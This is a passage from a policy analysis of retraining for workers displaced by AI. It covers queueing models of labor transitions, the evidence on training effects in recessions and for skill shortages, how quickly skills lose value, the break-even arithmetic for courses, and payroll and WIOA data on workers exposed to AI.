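moves per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number still retraining or searching, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 100,000 and a person would take a year on average without a queue. The average time is then 1.1 years with 20,000 people in the system and 3.2 years with 300,000.

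The model compares a slow and a fast transition to the same amount of automation. In the slow one, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use, and 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, for example by retiring early or going on disability benefits. In the fast one, AI takes 4.4 years, and 26 percent leave. At the peak of the slow transition, each additional displaced worker makes the others in the queue wait longer, which costs them the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Faster adoption also pushes more people into the same occupations at once, which lowers pay there.

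The 8 percent matches data on displaced workers, but the 26 percent depends on the assumed capacity. Levy Yeyati's main scenario assumes that about 2.6 percent of the workforce can move into new work each year, which would be 4.5 million Americans. That is far more than government courses could handle, although the figure includes everyone who finds new work, with or without a course. The model also keeps capacity fixed, but real governments can expand it. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, points out in a paper summarized by Work Shift that France used large subsidies to more than double its number of apprentices in five years, to 1 million. Five years would still be too slow for the fast transition, and some of those subsidies may have paid for training that employers would have provided anyway.

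*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, reaches a much more optimistic result. In its model, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent even if the cost of adopting AI falls by 90 percent and the exposure of jobs to it grows ninefold. Workers retrain, and firms still need them to produce things and to generate data for AI systems. The models differ mainly in emphasis. Chequer and colleagues ask whether workers will still be useful after twenty years of progress, while Levy Yeyati assumes they will be and asks how many will give up before then. A government could therefore face a serious problem in the first five years even if the optimistic model is right about year twenty.

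### Whether to train people in a slump

Card and colleagues found that employment programs had larger effects in recessions, particularly short recessions. Laid-off workers in Ohio likewise gained more from college courses when they began them during the Great Recession.

Harvard (2025), in an interview with Karen Ni, one of its economists, reports on a recent study of American job-training records in which displaced workers earned more after training across the board. But those gains came mainly from the most recent years in the data, when the labor market was tightest. Employers who are short of applicants may be more willing to hire someone with a new certificate.

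Crowding out could account for part of the disagreement. Most of the evaluations that Card and colleagues collected compare participants with other jobseekers, which, they acknowledge, does not capture effects on the wider labor market. In the French experiment, this comparison put the program's effect at 6.6 points in weak labor markets and 1.5 points elsewhere. The program looked better in weak markets because people without an offer did worse there. If the same thing happened in other recessions, some of the larger effects that Card and colleagues found reflect losses to other jobseekers.

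An AI shock could resemble either case. If AI eliminates bookkeeping jobs while hospitals and electrical contractors are short of staff, a bookkeeper loses little by leaving a shrinking occupation and will finish her course when employers in her new one need workers. If AI cuts hiring in many occupations at once, the situation is closer to that in the French areas with high unemployment, and lacks the recovery that makes training worthwhile in an ordinary recession. Lipson argues that governments should first work out whether jobseekers lack skills, can't find the right employer, cost too much for what they can produce, or face too few jobs. Training on its own cannot make up for a fall in hiring caused by AI.

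The job market in the occupation people are training for matters more than the national unemployment rate. A government that waited for a recession before starting a large program might train people for occupations where employers weren't hiring.

### Training for jobs that employers cannot fill

If a hospital has closed a ward because it can't find nurses, a newly trained nurse doesn't take anyone else's job. The ward reopens and treats patients, and the hospital may also need another cleaner and clerk. Training then increases what the economy produces, and an ordinary trial would understate the benefit because it wouldn't count the cleaner and the clerk.

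There is some evidence that this happens inside firms. Most American states offer employers grants to train their own workers. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) compared firms that used the grants with similar firms that did not, and found that the firms with grants kept growing for years afterwards. Their new vacancies shifted from professional jobs toward front-line ones and required less education and experience. This fits the idea that a skill shortage had been holding the firms back and that fixing it let them hire other people.

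The study doesn't show that total employment rose. Firms that apply for training money may already be planning to expand, and a growing firm may take customers and staff from its competitors. The grants also paid to train people who already had jobs, so they are a better model for preventing displacement than for helping displaced workers.

A shortage is also easy to overestimate. Employers may complain that they can't find nursing aides when the job pays too little to attract them. Training more aides would then fill some vacancies, but it would also help keep pay low, and many of the graduates would probably leave. A better sign of a shortage is that employers have raised pay and still can't fill the jobs.

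RAISE US could test the argument by copying the French design but offering a course instead of job-search help. Its four partner states could choose by lottery which towns got a large training program for a shortage occupation, then track all job seekers in those towns and the others. If training creates jobs, employment should rise across the whole town, but if trainees mainly take jobs that other job seekers would have had, only the trainees would gain.

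## How long a new skill must last to repay its cost

Even when retraining doesn't displace other workers, it is a poor investment if the skill loses its value before the extra pay has covered the cost. The case for retraining assumes that the skill will last long enough, which is harder to defend with AI because software that changes an occupation once can change it again soon after people have retrained for it. There is very little evidence for the claim, often made by skeptics of retraining, that skills now last only about five years, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Some arithmetic shows which programs are most at risk.

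### Where the five-year figure comes from

The claim that a skill has a half-life of about five years seems to go back to John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist of Xerox. He gave the figure in a TD Magazine interview, *John Seely Brown* (2013), crediting his book *A New Culture of Learning* but offering no data. He was arguing that companies should teach people at work, because the skills from a college or corporate course "are becoming outmoded again" by the time anyone finishes it. People who quote the figure rarely mean a half-life in the strict sense, which is the time it takes for the extra pay from a skill to fall by half.

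Ten years later the consulting firm BCG, also without citing a source, put the average half-life of a skill at less than five years, and at half that in some technical fields. *Reskilling in the Age of AI* (Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the claim in *Harvard Business Review*. The recruitment company Blue Arrow turned it into a claim about memory, that people forget at least half of a skill if they go five years without practicing it.

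Newer versions of the claim rest on opinion surveys. In 2026, Fuel50, which sells software to personnel departments, surveyed more than 800 personnel leaders. According to The Interview Guys' *Skills Now Expire Faster Than Companies Can Train You*, 53 percent of organizations said that critical skills in their industry become obsolete within three years, and 15 percent said within one. "Obsolete" could mean anything from a software update to the end of an occupation. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Reskilling Treadmill* (2026) makes the strongest form of the claim, that skills in AI-exposed work now become outdated faster than employers can update them.

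None of these sources measured pay, which determines whether a course was worth taking. A bookkeeper might replace half of what she knows over five years without losing income, because she learns each new system as it arrives.

### What economists have measured

The best evidence on how skills lose value comes from college graduates. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018) found that degrees in applied technical subjects such as engineering and computer science, which teach some of the most marketable skills, lose more than half of their pay advantage in the first decade of working life.

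The published version, *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020), attributes the fall to skills becoming obsolete, which offsets what workers learn on the job. Deming and Noray used nearly all online job postings from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers changed their job requirements. In fast-changing occupations, new requirements offset more of what workers learn, so pay rises less with age. Graduates in technical subjects tend to move to slower-changing occupations as they gain experience.

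Technical jobs change especially quickly, so most skills probably hold their value longer than this. The figure also compares graduates with one another, so the advantage can shrink because graduates in other subjects get raises. But IT is one of the fields that sector programs choose most often, and a help-desk job probably changes at a rate closer to that of a computer science graduate's job than a nurse's.

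Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared the employment of people with vocational and general schooling over whole careers in 11 countries. The vocational group was more likely to have jobs when young and less likely when old, most clearly in countries with large apprenticeship systems. They argue that general schooling makes people more adaptable. Some of the pattern could have other causes, such as physical work that people in their late fifties can no longer do.

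There is less evidence for AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Junior technical positions had become a smaller share of hiring, and hiring managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. An AI developer's study of itself is a poor guide to a hospital or an insurer, and this one does not estimate a half-life for skills. But short courses mostly teach people to carry out technical tasks, a kind of skill these managers now value relatively less.

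### The value of a gain that fades

Suppose a course raises someone's yearly pay by g, and the raise shrinks by half every h years. After t years it is g × 2^(−t/h), which is the same as g × e^(−(ln 2/h)t). Money that arrives later is also worth less, so discounting at a yearly rate r multiplies this by e^(−rt). Adding up every year of a long career gives:

value of the gain = g / (r + ln 2 / h)

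The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so a five-year half-life has the same effect as adding nearly 14 percentage points to the interest rate. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the average gain of $1,000 a year would be worth about $33,300 if it never faded, about $10,100 if it had a half-life of ten years, and about $5,900 if it had a half-life of five. The average program costs $13,000, so the gain must have a half-life of at least about 15 years to cover the cost. If the five-year figure were right and applied to pay, the average program would return less than half its cost.

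A gain of $5,000 a year covers the same $13,000 with a half-life of only about two years. Per Scholas produced gains close to $5,000 a year in two separate trials. The size of the gain therefore matters much more than one would expect from the argument over half-lives.

The 15-year requirement is somewhat too strict because it uses the $13,000 cost per participant rather than the $9,100 cost per offer. At $9,100, the average program would break even with a half-life of just under nine years, close to what Deming and Noray found for technical degrees.

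### Lost pay and short careers

A new skill must last longer to repay its cost for displaced workers because of lock-in, which came to $12,000 in the earlier example of a six-month course and a $3,000-a-month job. The table adds lost pay to the price of several programs and gives the half-life at which each breaks even, assuming a long career and a gain that starts at once.

| Program and trainee | Yearly gain | Total cost | Half-life needed |
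|---|---|---|---|
| Average program, no lost pay | $1,000 | $13,000 | 15 years |
| Average program, $12,000 lost pay | $1,000 | $25,000 | 69 years |
| $5,000 gain, no lost pay | $5,000 | $13,000 | 2 years |
| $5,000 gain, $12,000 lost pay | $5,000 | $25,000 | 4 years |
| Year Up | $8,000 | $28,290 | 3 years |
| Project QUEST, no lost pay | $6,000 | $14,400 | 2 years |
| Project QUEST, clerk who gives up $60,000 | $6,000 | $74,400 | 14 years |

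The average program does not repay the displaced worker's costs under any plausible half-life for the new skill. Even if the government paid for the whole course, the skill would need a half-life of 13 years for her to recover her own $12,000. At Project QUEST, the former records clerk would be relying on a nursing or technical qualification to keep most of its value into the 2040s, which could be sensible for nursing but would be reckless for network administration.

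Who pays also affects the decision. Abt Global (2021) proposed that the government cover half of Year Up's cost, about $14,000 per participant, and estimated that this could help as many as a million young adults. For a million participants, taxpayers would pay about $14 billion. Employers would have to keep paying the other half, which they would do only while they wanted the interns.

A short remaining career limits the gain from a new skill. For someone with 15 working years left, a raise of $1,000 a year that never fades has a present value of only about $12,100, which is not enough to recover a $13,000 cost.

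The faster skills lose value, the less a trainee's age matters. If training raised pay by $5,000 a year and the gain never faded, a 55-year-old with ten years left to work would get about $43,000 and a 30-year-old with 35 years left about $108,000. If the gain halved every five years, they would get about $24,000 and $29,600, because the younger worker's raise would have nearly disappeared by her late forties. If AI does shorten the life of skills, a program that turns away people in their fifties would give up much smaller gains than it would today. The older worker may still have to give up higher wages than the younger one to attend.

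### How fast gains have faded so far

Trials give mixed evidence on how long the gains from retraining last. In Roodman and Massenkoff's review, the employment gain fell from 2.8 percentage points in the second year to 1.7 in the third to fifth. If it fell at a steady rate and the 1.7 figure describes the fourth year, its half-life was a little under three years. An earnings gain of $1,000 a year that faded at the same rate would be worth about $3,600.

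A starting gain of $1,000 would need a half-life of about 17 years to add up, at 3 percent interest, to the $14,146 lifetime gain that The Stochastic Parrot reports. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless earnings gains last much longer than employment gains, as they sometimes do, for example at Year Up. The later average may also come from a different set of trials, since not every evaluator followed people for five years. Even so, the conclusion that the average program breaks even assumes a durability that the employment results don't support.

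Hyman estimated that the yearly gain from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for displaced workers, fell by nearly half between the third and eighth years, though with wide margins of error. But Leung and Pei (2023) found that the gains from college courses kept growing for ten years among the earliest enrollees in Ohio. The formula doesn't allow for growing gains.

The strongest evidence of lasting gains comes from sector programs. Chetty and colleagues found that programs with large effects two years after enrollment still had large effects 10 to 15 years after enrollment, and that programs with little early effect usually had little later. Ninety percent of Year Up participants changed jobs within five years, and those who did were still earning $5,762 a year more than the model predicted they would have without the program. The researchers conclude that the programs put people on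 a career ladder.

This suggests that how quickly a course's content goes out of date is a poor guide to how quickly the raise fades. A certificate in the network equipment of 2012 is worth little now, but it got people into jobs where they learned about the equipment of 2015 and 2020. In Deming and Noray's terms, their learning on the job could keep up with obsolescence.

AI could break this pattern if employers use software for junior technical work, because graduates would then never get the jobs that would have kept their skills current. The people Chetty and colleagues could follow for 10 to 15 years started their careers well before chatbots could do office work. Year Up, which has data on more recent groups, raised yearly earnings by an estimated $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017 and $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022. The tax records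 end in 2025, so the last figure covers at most three years. A good program was still producing large gains in the first years of generative AI, but the drop from 2017 could have many causes and is weak evidence about future gains.

### Making the gain last longer or the course cheaper

Defenders of retraining can argue that programs should teach skills that stay useful longer. In testimony to Canada's Parliament (transcript on openparliament.ca), an economist argued that strengthening literacy, numeracy and document use, perhaps through a year at a community college, pays off more than retraining for a specific occupation. Work Shift reports that Rachel Lipson, who favors more apprenticeships, also warns that job-specific skills can become obsolete.

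General skills, however, seem to raise pay less when adults learn them in short courses, as with the basic reading and math classes in the meta-analysis by Greenberg and coauthors. If a course adds $500 a year, that gain needs a half-life of about 13 years to match a gain of $1,000 a year with a half-life of five. The benefits of general schooling may well last that long, but Hanushek's evidence comes from people who were schooled when young. Judgment and autonomy, the qualities that Anthropic's managers look for, are probably even harder to teach in six months.

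Shorter courses reduce lost pay, which is usually the larger cost for someone who could be working. With a $1,000 gain and a five-year half-life, the total cost has to stay below $5,900. A worker who could earn $3,000 a month would lose more than that in two months away from work, before tuition. A refresher every five years, to restore the $500 that has faded, would have to cost less than $3,000 including lost pay. Evening and online courses could meet that limit, but most full-time courses couldn't. Short courses may also teach skills that fade sooner, as they did in West Germany, where only the two-year retraining still had an effect when the records ended.

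Repeated training is easiest for people who still have an employer. BCG reports that many companies spend as much as 1.5 percent of revenue on learning, and that Ericsson trained more than 15,000 employees in AI and automation in three years. These figures don't measure whether the training worked, and BCG concedes that companies have lacked rigor in measuring that. A displaced worker has no employer to pay for the next round, so a public program would have to keep in touch with its graduates for years after placing them, whereas training vouchers pay for one course at a time.

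AI itself might shorten the course. Suppose an AI tutor let the displaced worker finish in three months instead of six, at half the price. She would lose only one month's pay, because she would have spent the other two looking for work anyway, and the total cost would fall from $25,000 to $9,500. The average gain would then need a half-life of about nine years to break even, down from 69. No other change discussed here lowers the break-even half-life as much.

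Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar speed-up in a study of customer-support staff. Agents with two months on the job and an AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. The most experienced agents gained little, so the tool narrowed the gap between novices and veterans. If that happens widely, people will learn occupations faster, but employers will pay a smaller premium for the skills. The best case for a training program is AI that can teach a skill well but can't do the work itself to a good standard, which is possible for nursing or electrical work and unlikely for bookkeeping.

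### If AI overtakes people at most tasks within a few years

A half-life describes extra pay that fades gradually, but in the hardest case the extra pay continues in full for a while and then stops, because AI can do the whole job and employers have begun to use it. If a six-month course begins in January 2027, costs $13,000 and adds $5,000 a year, the gain covers the cost by about the spring of 2030. Including $12,000 of lost pay moves that date to late 2032. A two-year course with the same start date would not finish until 2029.

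Some forecasters expect faster progress in AI. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That is one group's estimate, and AI can become able to do a job well before it replaces the people who do it, because employers need time to reorganize and some jobs require a body or a license. Even in Levy Yeyati's fast transition, AI takes more than four years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use.

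Nobody has to pick a date to use such forecasts. Let p be the yearly rate at which AI might end the gain altogether. It enters the formula in the same way as fading:

expected value = g / (r + ln 2 / h + p)

If the gain does not otherwise fade, a $13,000 course that raises pay by $5,000 a year breaks even at a 30 percent chance each year that AI wipes out the gain. That break-even chance falls to about 16 percent if the trainee also loses $12,000 in pay. For the average program, it is less than 5 percent without lost pay and only about 1 percent with it. So someone who takes short AI timelines seriously should still support the best sector programs for trainees who give up little pay, but the average course stops being worthwhile at much lower odds of AI wiping out the gain.

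*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, which vary widely. Without AI, the US economy grows to $33.6 trillion by January 2030. AI adds less than 2 percent to that in the modest scenario and about a third in the extreme one, for a total of $44.4 trillion. In the modest scenario, skills might lose value hardly any faster than they do now. In the extreme one, the country could afford to support displaced workers whether or not their retraining repaid its cost, provided the government taxed and shared some of the extra output.

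The calculation so far assumes that what the trainee would earn without the course stays the same, but a fast AI transition would change that too. If AI eliminates both the help-desk job she trained for and the office job she would otherwise have had, the course is worth nothing. If it eliminates only the office job, the gain from training as a nurse could be most of a nurse's salary. Retraining similarly paid off so well for injured Danish workers because they would otherwise have lived on disability benefits. A fast transition could therefore make some courses worthless and others more valuable than any trial has found, depending on which occupations still employ people.

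## Workers exposed to AI and the jobs they could move to

Retraining helps only if some occupation is hiring when the course ends and AI doesn't soon shrink that occupation too. By late 2026, AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States, and employment outside white-collar work was still growing. The clearest sign of harm was among young people trying to start careers in occupations exposed to AI, and programs for displaced workers do not reach them.

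### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

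Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent from 2022 to June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

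The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than young workers elsewhere. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US with a similar finding for white-collar work as a whole. The report estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, mostly because employers hired fewer people. It also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

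Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) cites a New York Fed survey in which many firms that adopted AI said they were retraining staff rather than laying them off. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in California who are exposed to AI.

Nobody knows how much of the gap in young workers' employment growth AI caused. Before adjustments, their employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which chance could explain, after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt them because its abilities overlap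 most with graduates' work. The strongest evidence that AI played a part comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern where they mostly used it as an aid.

Unemployment figures show less harm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. This held when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Anthropic had also found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

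These results are compatible with the payroll data if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other ones. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a warehouse is employed, but may have lost years of higher pay. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data fell by only 2 percent.

Call centers are often the first example people give of an industry that AI will shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any quarter since 2009. The decline has been gradual and uneven. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

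### People who were never hired

If AI mainly reduces hiring, most of the people it harms are not displaced workers. One example is a 23-year-old with an accounting degree who would have got a junior bookkeeping job in 2021 and can't get one now. No employer laid her off, so she doesn't qualify for WIOA's dislocated worker fund, and a program modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance would have no layoff to investigate. Without recent work, she probably has no unemployment insurance. She could apply to WIOA's adult fund, but that fund gives low-income people priority for training.

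A government looking for this kind of harm should count layoffs and also how many people in their early twenties get jobs in exposed occupations, as the payroll study does.

She may need practical experience more than a course. Brynjolfsson and colleagues hypothesize that AI can replace knowledge people learn from books and formal instruction more easily than knowledge they pick up through practice, which would explain why experienced workers have done better. If they are right, a short classroom course would mostly teach the kind of knowledge AI can more easily replace. An apprenticeship or paid internship would give her some practical knowledge. The best evidence that this can work for people her age comes from the trial of Year Up, which includes six-month internships, though the trial was not aimed at college graduates.

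The slowdown in hiring also affects older people who lose their jobs. Hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group, in both exposed and unexposed occupations. A 45-year-old bookkeeper may be less likely to lose her job than she was before the pandemic, but if she loses it, she will probably find it harder to get another.

### What exposed workers gained from federal training

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of retraining for exposed workers. It uses federal records of people who received WIOA services, starting with 1.67 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023. Local boards decide whether to report occupations, and only 22 percent of the spells had complete codes. Dropping spells with other missing information left 108,215 for the analysis.

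Each trainee was matched with someone who got only job-search help from the public employment service. The two had left their programs in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They were also as alike as possible in sex, age, race, education, location and use of public benefits. An occupation counted as exposed if raters had judged its tasks more suitable for machine learning than those of the median occupation. The most common exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed.

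The trainees had earned an average of about $40,000 a year in 2010 prices, or roughly $60,000 today, so they are closer to laid-off office workers than the participants in most American trials are.

In the three quarters after the program, trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned $1,470 a quarter more than matched comparison workers, a gain of about 14 percent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. Trainees who named an exposed occupation as their target gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations. That average seems to include people aiming at exposed jobs. If they made up half of the group, the other half gained about $1,900, and those aiming at exposed jobs gained about 45 percent less.

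A later version of the paper adds data for 2024 and reports different results. The two versions compare as follows.

| | August 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly gain, trainees from exposed occupations | $1,470 on average | About $1,000 before 2020, about $3,000 in 2022–2024 |
| Quarterly gain, trainees from less exposed occupations | Larger, but mostly from the most recent years | High throughout |
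| Main explanation | Employers were short of applicants | Trainees moved into less exposed occupations |

The change in explanation matters for policy. If training paid off because employers were short of applicants, the gains should shrink now that hiring has slowed. If it paid off because people left exposed occupations, the gains could last or even grow. The later version's results for less exposed trainees favor the second explanation, because a shortage of applicants should have raised their gains too, but the earlier version found that their gains did rise. Another posting of the abstract by Hyman and colleagues gives trivially different figures, $900 and $2,900. The changed result for less exposed trainees is a better reason to treat the estimates as provisional.

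### Why the gains may be overstated

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, the same as Chetty and colleagues estimated for Year Up's 2017 group. A typical voucher costs a small fraction of what Year Up does, so it is hard to believe that ordinary vouchers did as well as the best sector program in the country. Earlier matching studies add to the doubt, since they found no gain for displaced workers who trained under the same system.

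The matching could miss differences in motivation. Most local areas require a training plan, so people who get training have already shown some persistence. If persistent people also find better jobs, the comparison overstates the benefit of training. Hyman and colleagues reply that caseworkers decide who trains, which adds some randomness, as it did in Denmark. But their records don't identify the caseworker, so they couldn't compare caseworkers who approve training readily with those who don't, as the Danish economists did. Matching can also understate the benefit. In Denmark, it made training look harmful when it probably helped.

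Trainees and their matches had earned similar amounts in the three quarters before entering, which supports the matching because the economists did not match on earnings. But three quarters is too short a period to tell a bad year from someone's normal pay.

The estimates also leave out lock-in, the earnings people lose while they are in training, because the comparison starts when they leave the program. Trainees were enrolled for one or two quarters longer than their matches. A trainee who would otherwise have been earning $11,000 a quarter would need two to four years of the $1,470 quarterly gain to make up the lost pay. The records cover only nine months, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts that long.

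Comparisons between groups of trainees are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. If persistence inflates everyone's gain by about the same amount, it doesn't affect the finding that exposed workers gained less from aiming at other exposed jobs. That finding could still be wrong if people who chose exposed targets differed in some other way, such as living where few other jobs were available.

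### What "AI retrainable" means

Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them and trained ended up, on average, with higher pay and work more exposed to AI. They call this a large share for a fairly low-income group.

The share is less impressive when compared with chance. If training had no effect on pay or exposure, a trainee would have an even chance of earning more than her match and an even chance of working in a more exposed occupation. If those chances were independent, 25 percent of trainees would do both. In the study, 26 to 28 percent did both, rising to 34 percent at most with a newer measure of exposure based on language models.

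They also ranked occupations with an "AI Retrainability Index". In simplified form, the score for an old occupation is:

score = (extra rise in exposure) × (extra rise in pay, rescaled from 0 to 1)

Each "extra" rise is the trainees' change minus their matches' change, and the full index adds this up over all the occupations people moved to. Rescaling sets the worst pay result to 0 and the best to 1. If the results range from a 20 percent loss to a 30 percent gain, trainees who lost 5 percent relative to their matches get a pay score of 15/50, or 0.3. Their occupation can therefore have a positive index even though training left them worse off, as long as their new jobs were more exposed.

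Only three broad groups scored above zero: legal work (mostly paralegals), computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. The ranking depended much more on the rise in exposure than on pay, so it identifies people who move into AI-heavy work, which isn't necessarily where they should go. A former paralegal who retrains for a more exposed job may be paid well for nine months and then be displaced again.

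### Evidence that training seldom led to less routine work

Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy used the same federal records but reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* Only about 5 percent of the 23 million participation records involved formal training. Most participants got lighter help, such as job matching or career counseling. Among people with usable records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

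The index runs from −1 to 1 and gives equal weight to the change in pay and the change in how routine the work is, both mentally and manually. The median score was 0.01, meaning almost no change. Seventy-six percent of trainees had higher pay after the program than before, but they had started at about half the earnings of people who didn't train, so much of the rise may be ordinary recovery.

Jacobs and Canedy call training's effect on routine work slight, but their figures are a bit more favorable. Thirty-nine percent of trainees moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22 percent of people who didn't train. But trainees chose to apply, so the courses may not have caused the difference.

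These findings don't contradict those of Hyman and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things and one covers everyone in the system while the other covers only the few who trained. A program that trains one participant in twenty can help those trainees and still do little for the workforce.

Hyman and colleagues define a safer job as one less exposed to AI, while Jacobs and Canedy define it as one with less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy chose their measure because computers mostly automated routine work between 2017 and 2023. They argue that AI exposure doesn't distinguish jobs that AI will replace from jobs that it will make more productive. An office clerk who becomes a packager has moved to a job that is less exposed to AI but may be more routine. A packager who becomes a paralegal has moved to one that is more exposed but less routine. Hyman and colleagues would count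 only the first as a move to a safer job, and Jacobs and Canedy would probably count only the second.

The studies' findings on timing also seem to conflict. Jacobs and Canedy report that the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, the same period in which the later version of the other paper finds the largest gains from training. But they have no comparison group for that trend. If people who got only job-search help did worse in those years while trainees held steady, the average outcome would fall even as the gap between the two groups widened.

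Both studies also depend on the small share of records that have occupation codes, about 1 percent in Jacobs and Canedy's case. They suspect that places with good records also run better programs, which would make both papers' results too favorable.

### Clerical workers with few ways out

The workers most exposed to AI are not always the ones who would suffer most from losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure with an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with changing jobs. The index covers 356 occupations and gives equal weight to workers' savings, the number of growing occupations that use similar skills, the population density of the places where workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over.

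An estimated 37.1 million Americans work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for capacity to adapt, such as software developer, financial manager and lawyer. But 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them are women. Most of these 6.1 million workers are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists or medical secretaries. They make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and small state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

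The evidence is stronger for some parts of the index than for others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research finding that, around the Great Recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Savings, by contrast, let people search for longer and keep paying their bills, but most studies find that they do little to raise pay in the next job. A high score therefore partly means that a worker can afford to be unemployed.

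A displaced software developer may not recover her pay, and she could lose far more income than a receptionist even if she is in no danger of losing her home. One study found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, although other research finds that educated workers lose less.

The index also assumes that other occupations stay as they are. It relies on government job forecasts to judge which occupations are growing, and Anthropic notes that such forecasts have added little to a simple extension of past trends. Most of the evidence comes from plant closures and similar events that left related occupations intact. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that if AI affects related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than any trait of the worker. This is a serious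 problem for clerks, because a payroll clerk's skills would transfer most easily to other clerical jobs, which are shrinking for the same reason as hers.

### Where the clerks could go

For now, there are jobs outside office work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, according to Irwin and Brown, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Federal trainees already tend to move into jobs outside the office. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 16.1 percent were truck drivers after the program, 5.2 percent were registered nurses, 4.8 percent were practical nurses and 3.1 percent were medical assistants. Brookings lists health care and transportation as the most common fields for WIOA's occupational courses.

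Truck driving scores low on measures of AI exposure, but these measures cover only software that handles information, and several companies are developing self-driving trucks. Health care looks safer and already employs many of the clerks as medical secretaries. Its jobs vary widely in pay, though. A records clerk who earned $42,000 would earn more as a registered nurse, but programs like Project QUEST take about two years to train people for that job. Becoming a nursing assistant takes much less training, but she would earn less than $25,000, a bigger pay cut than the $12,000 she would take in a store job.

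The federal retraining system is also too small to move this many people. If AI displaced one in ten of the 6.1 million clerical and other vulnerable workers in one year, those 610,000 people would be at least three times as many as WIOA's adult and dislocated worker funds train in a year. In Laramie or Springfield, even a fully funded program would soon fill the openings at the local hospital.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that the government should make sure such openings exist. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Most small towns need more of all three, so the idea suits places where displaced clerks have the fewest other employers. But it would help the clerks recover their lost earnings only if the new jobs paid much better than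 most care work does now.

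## Wage insurance, job-search help and other alternatives

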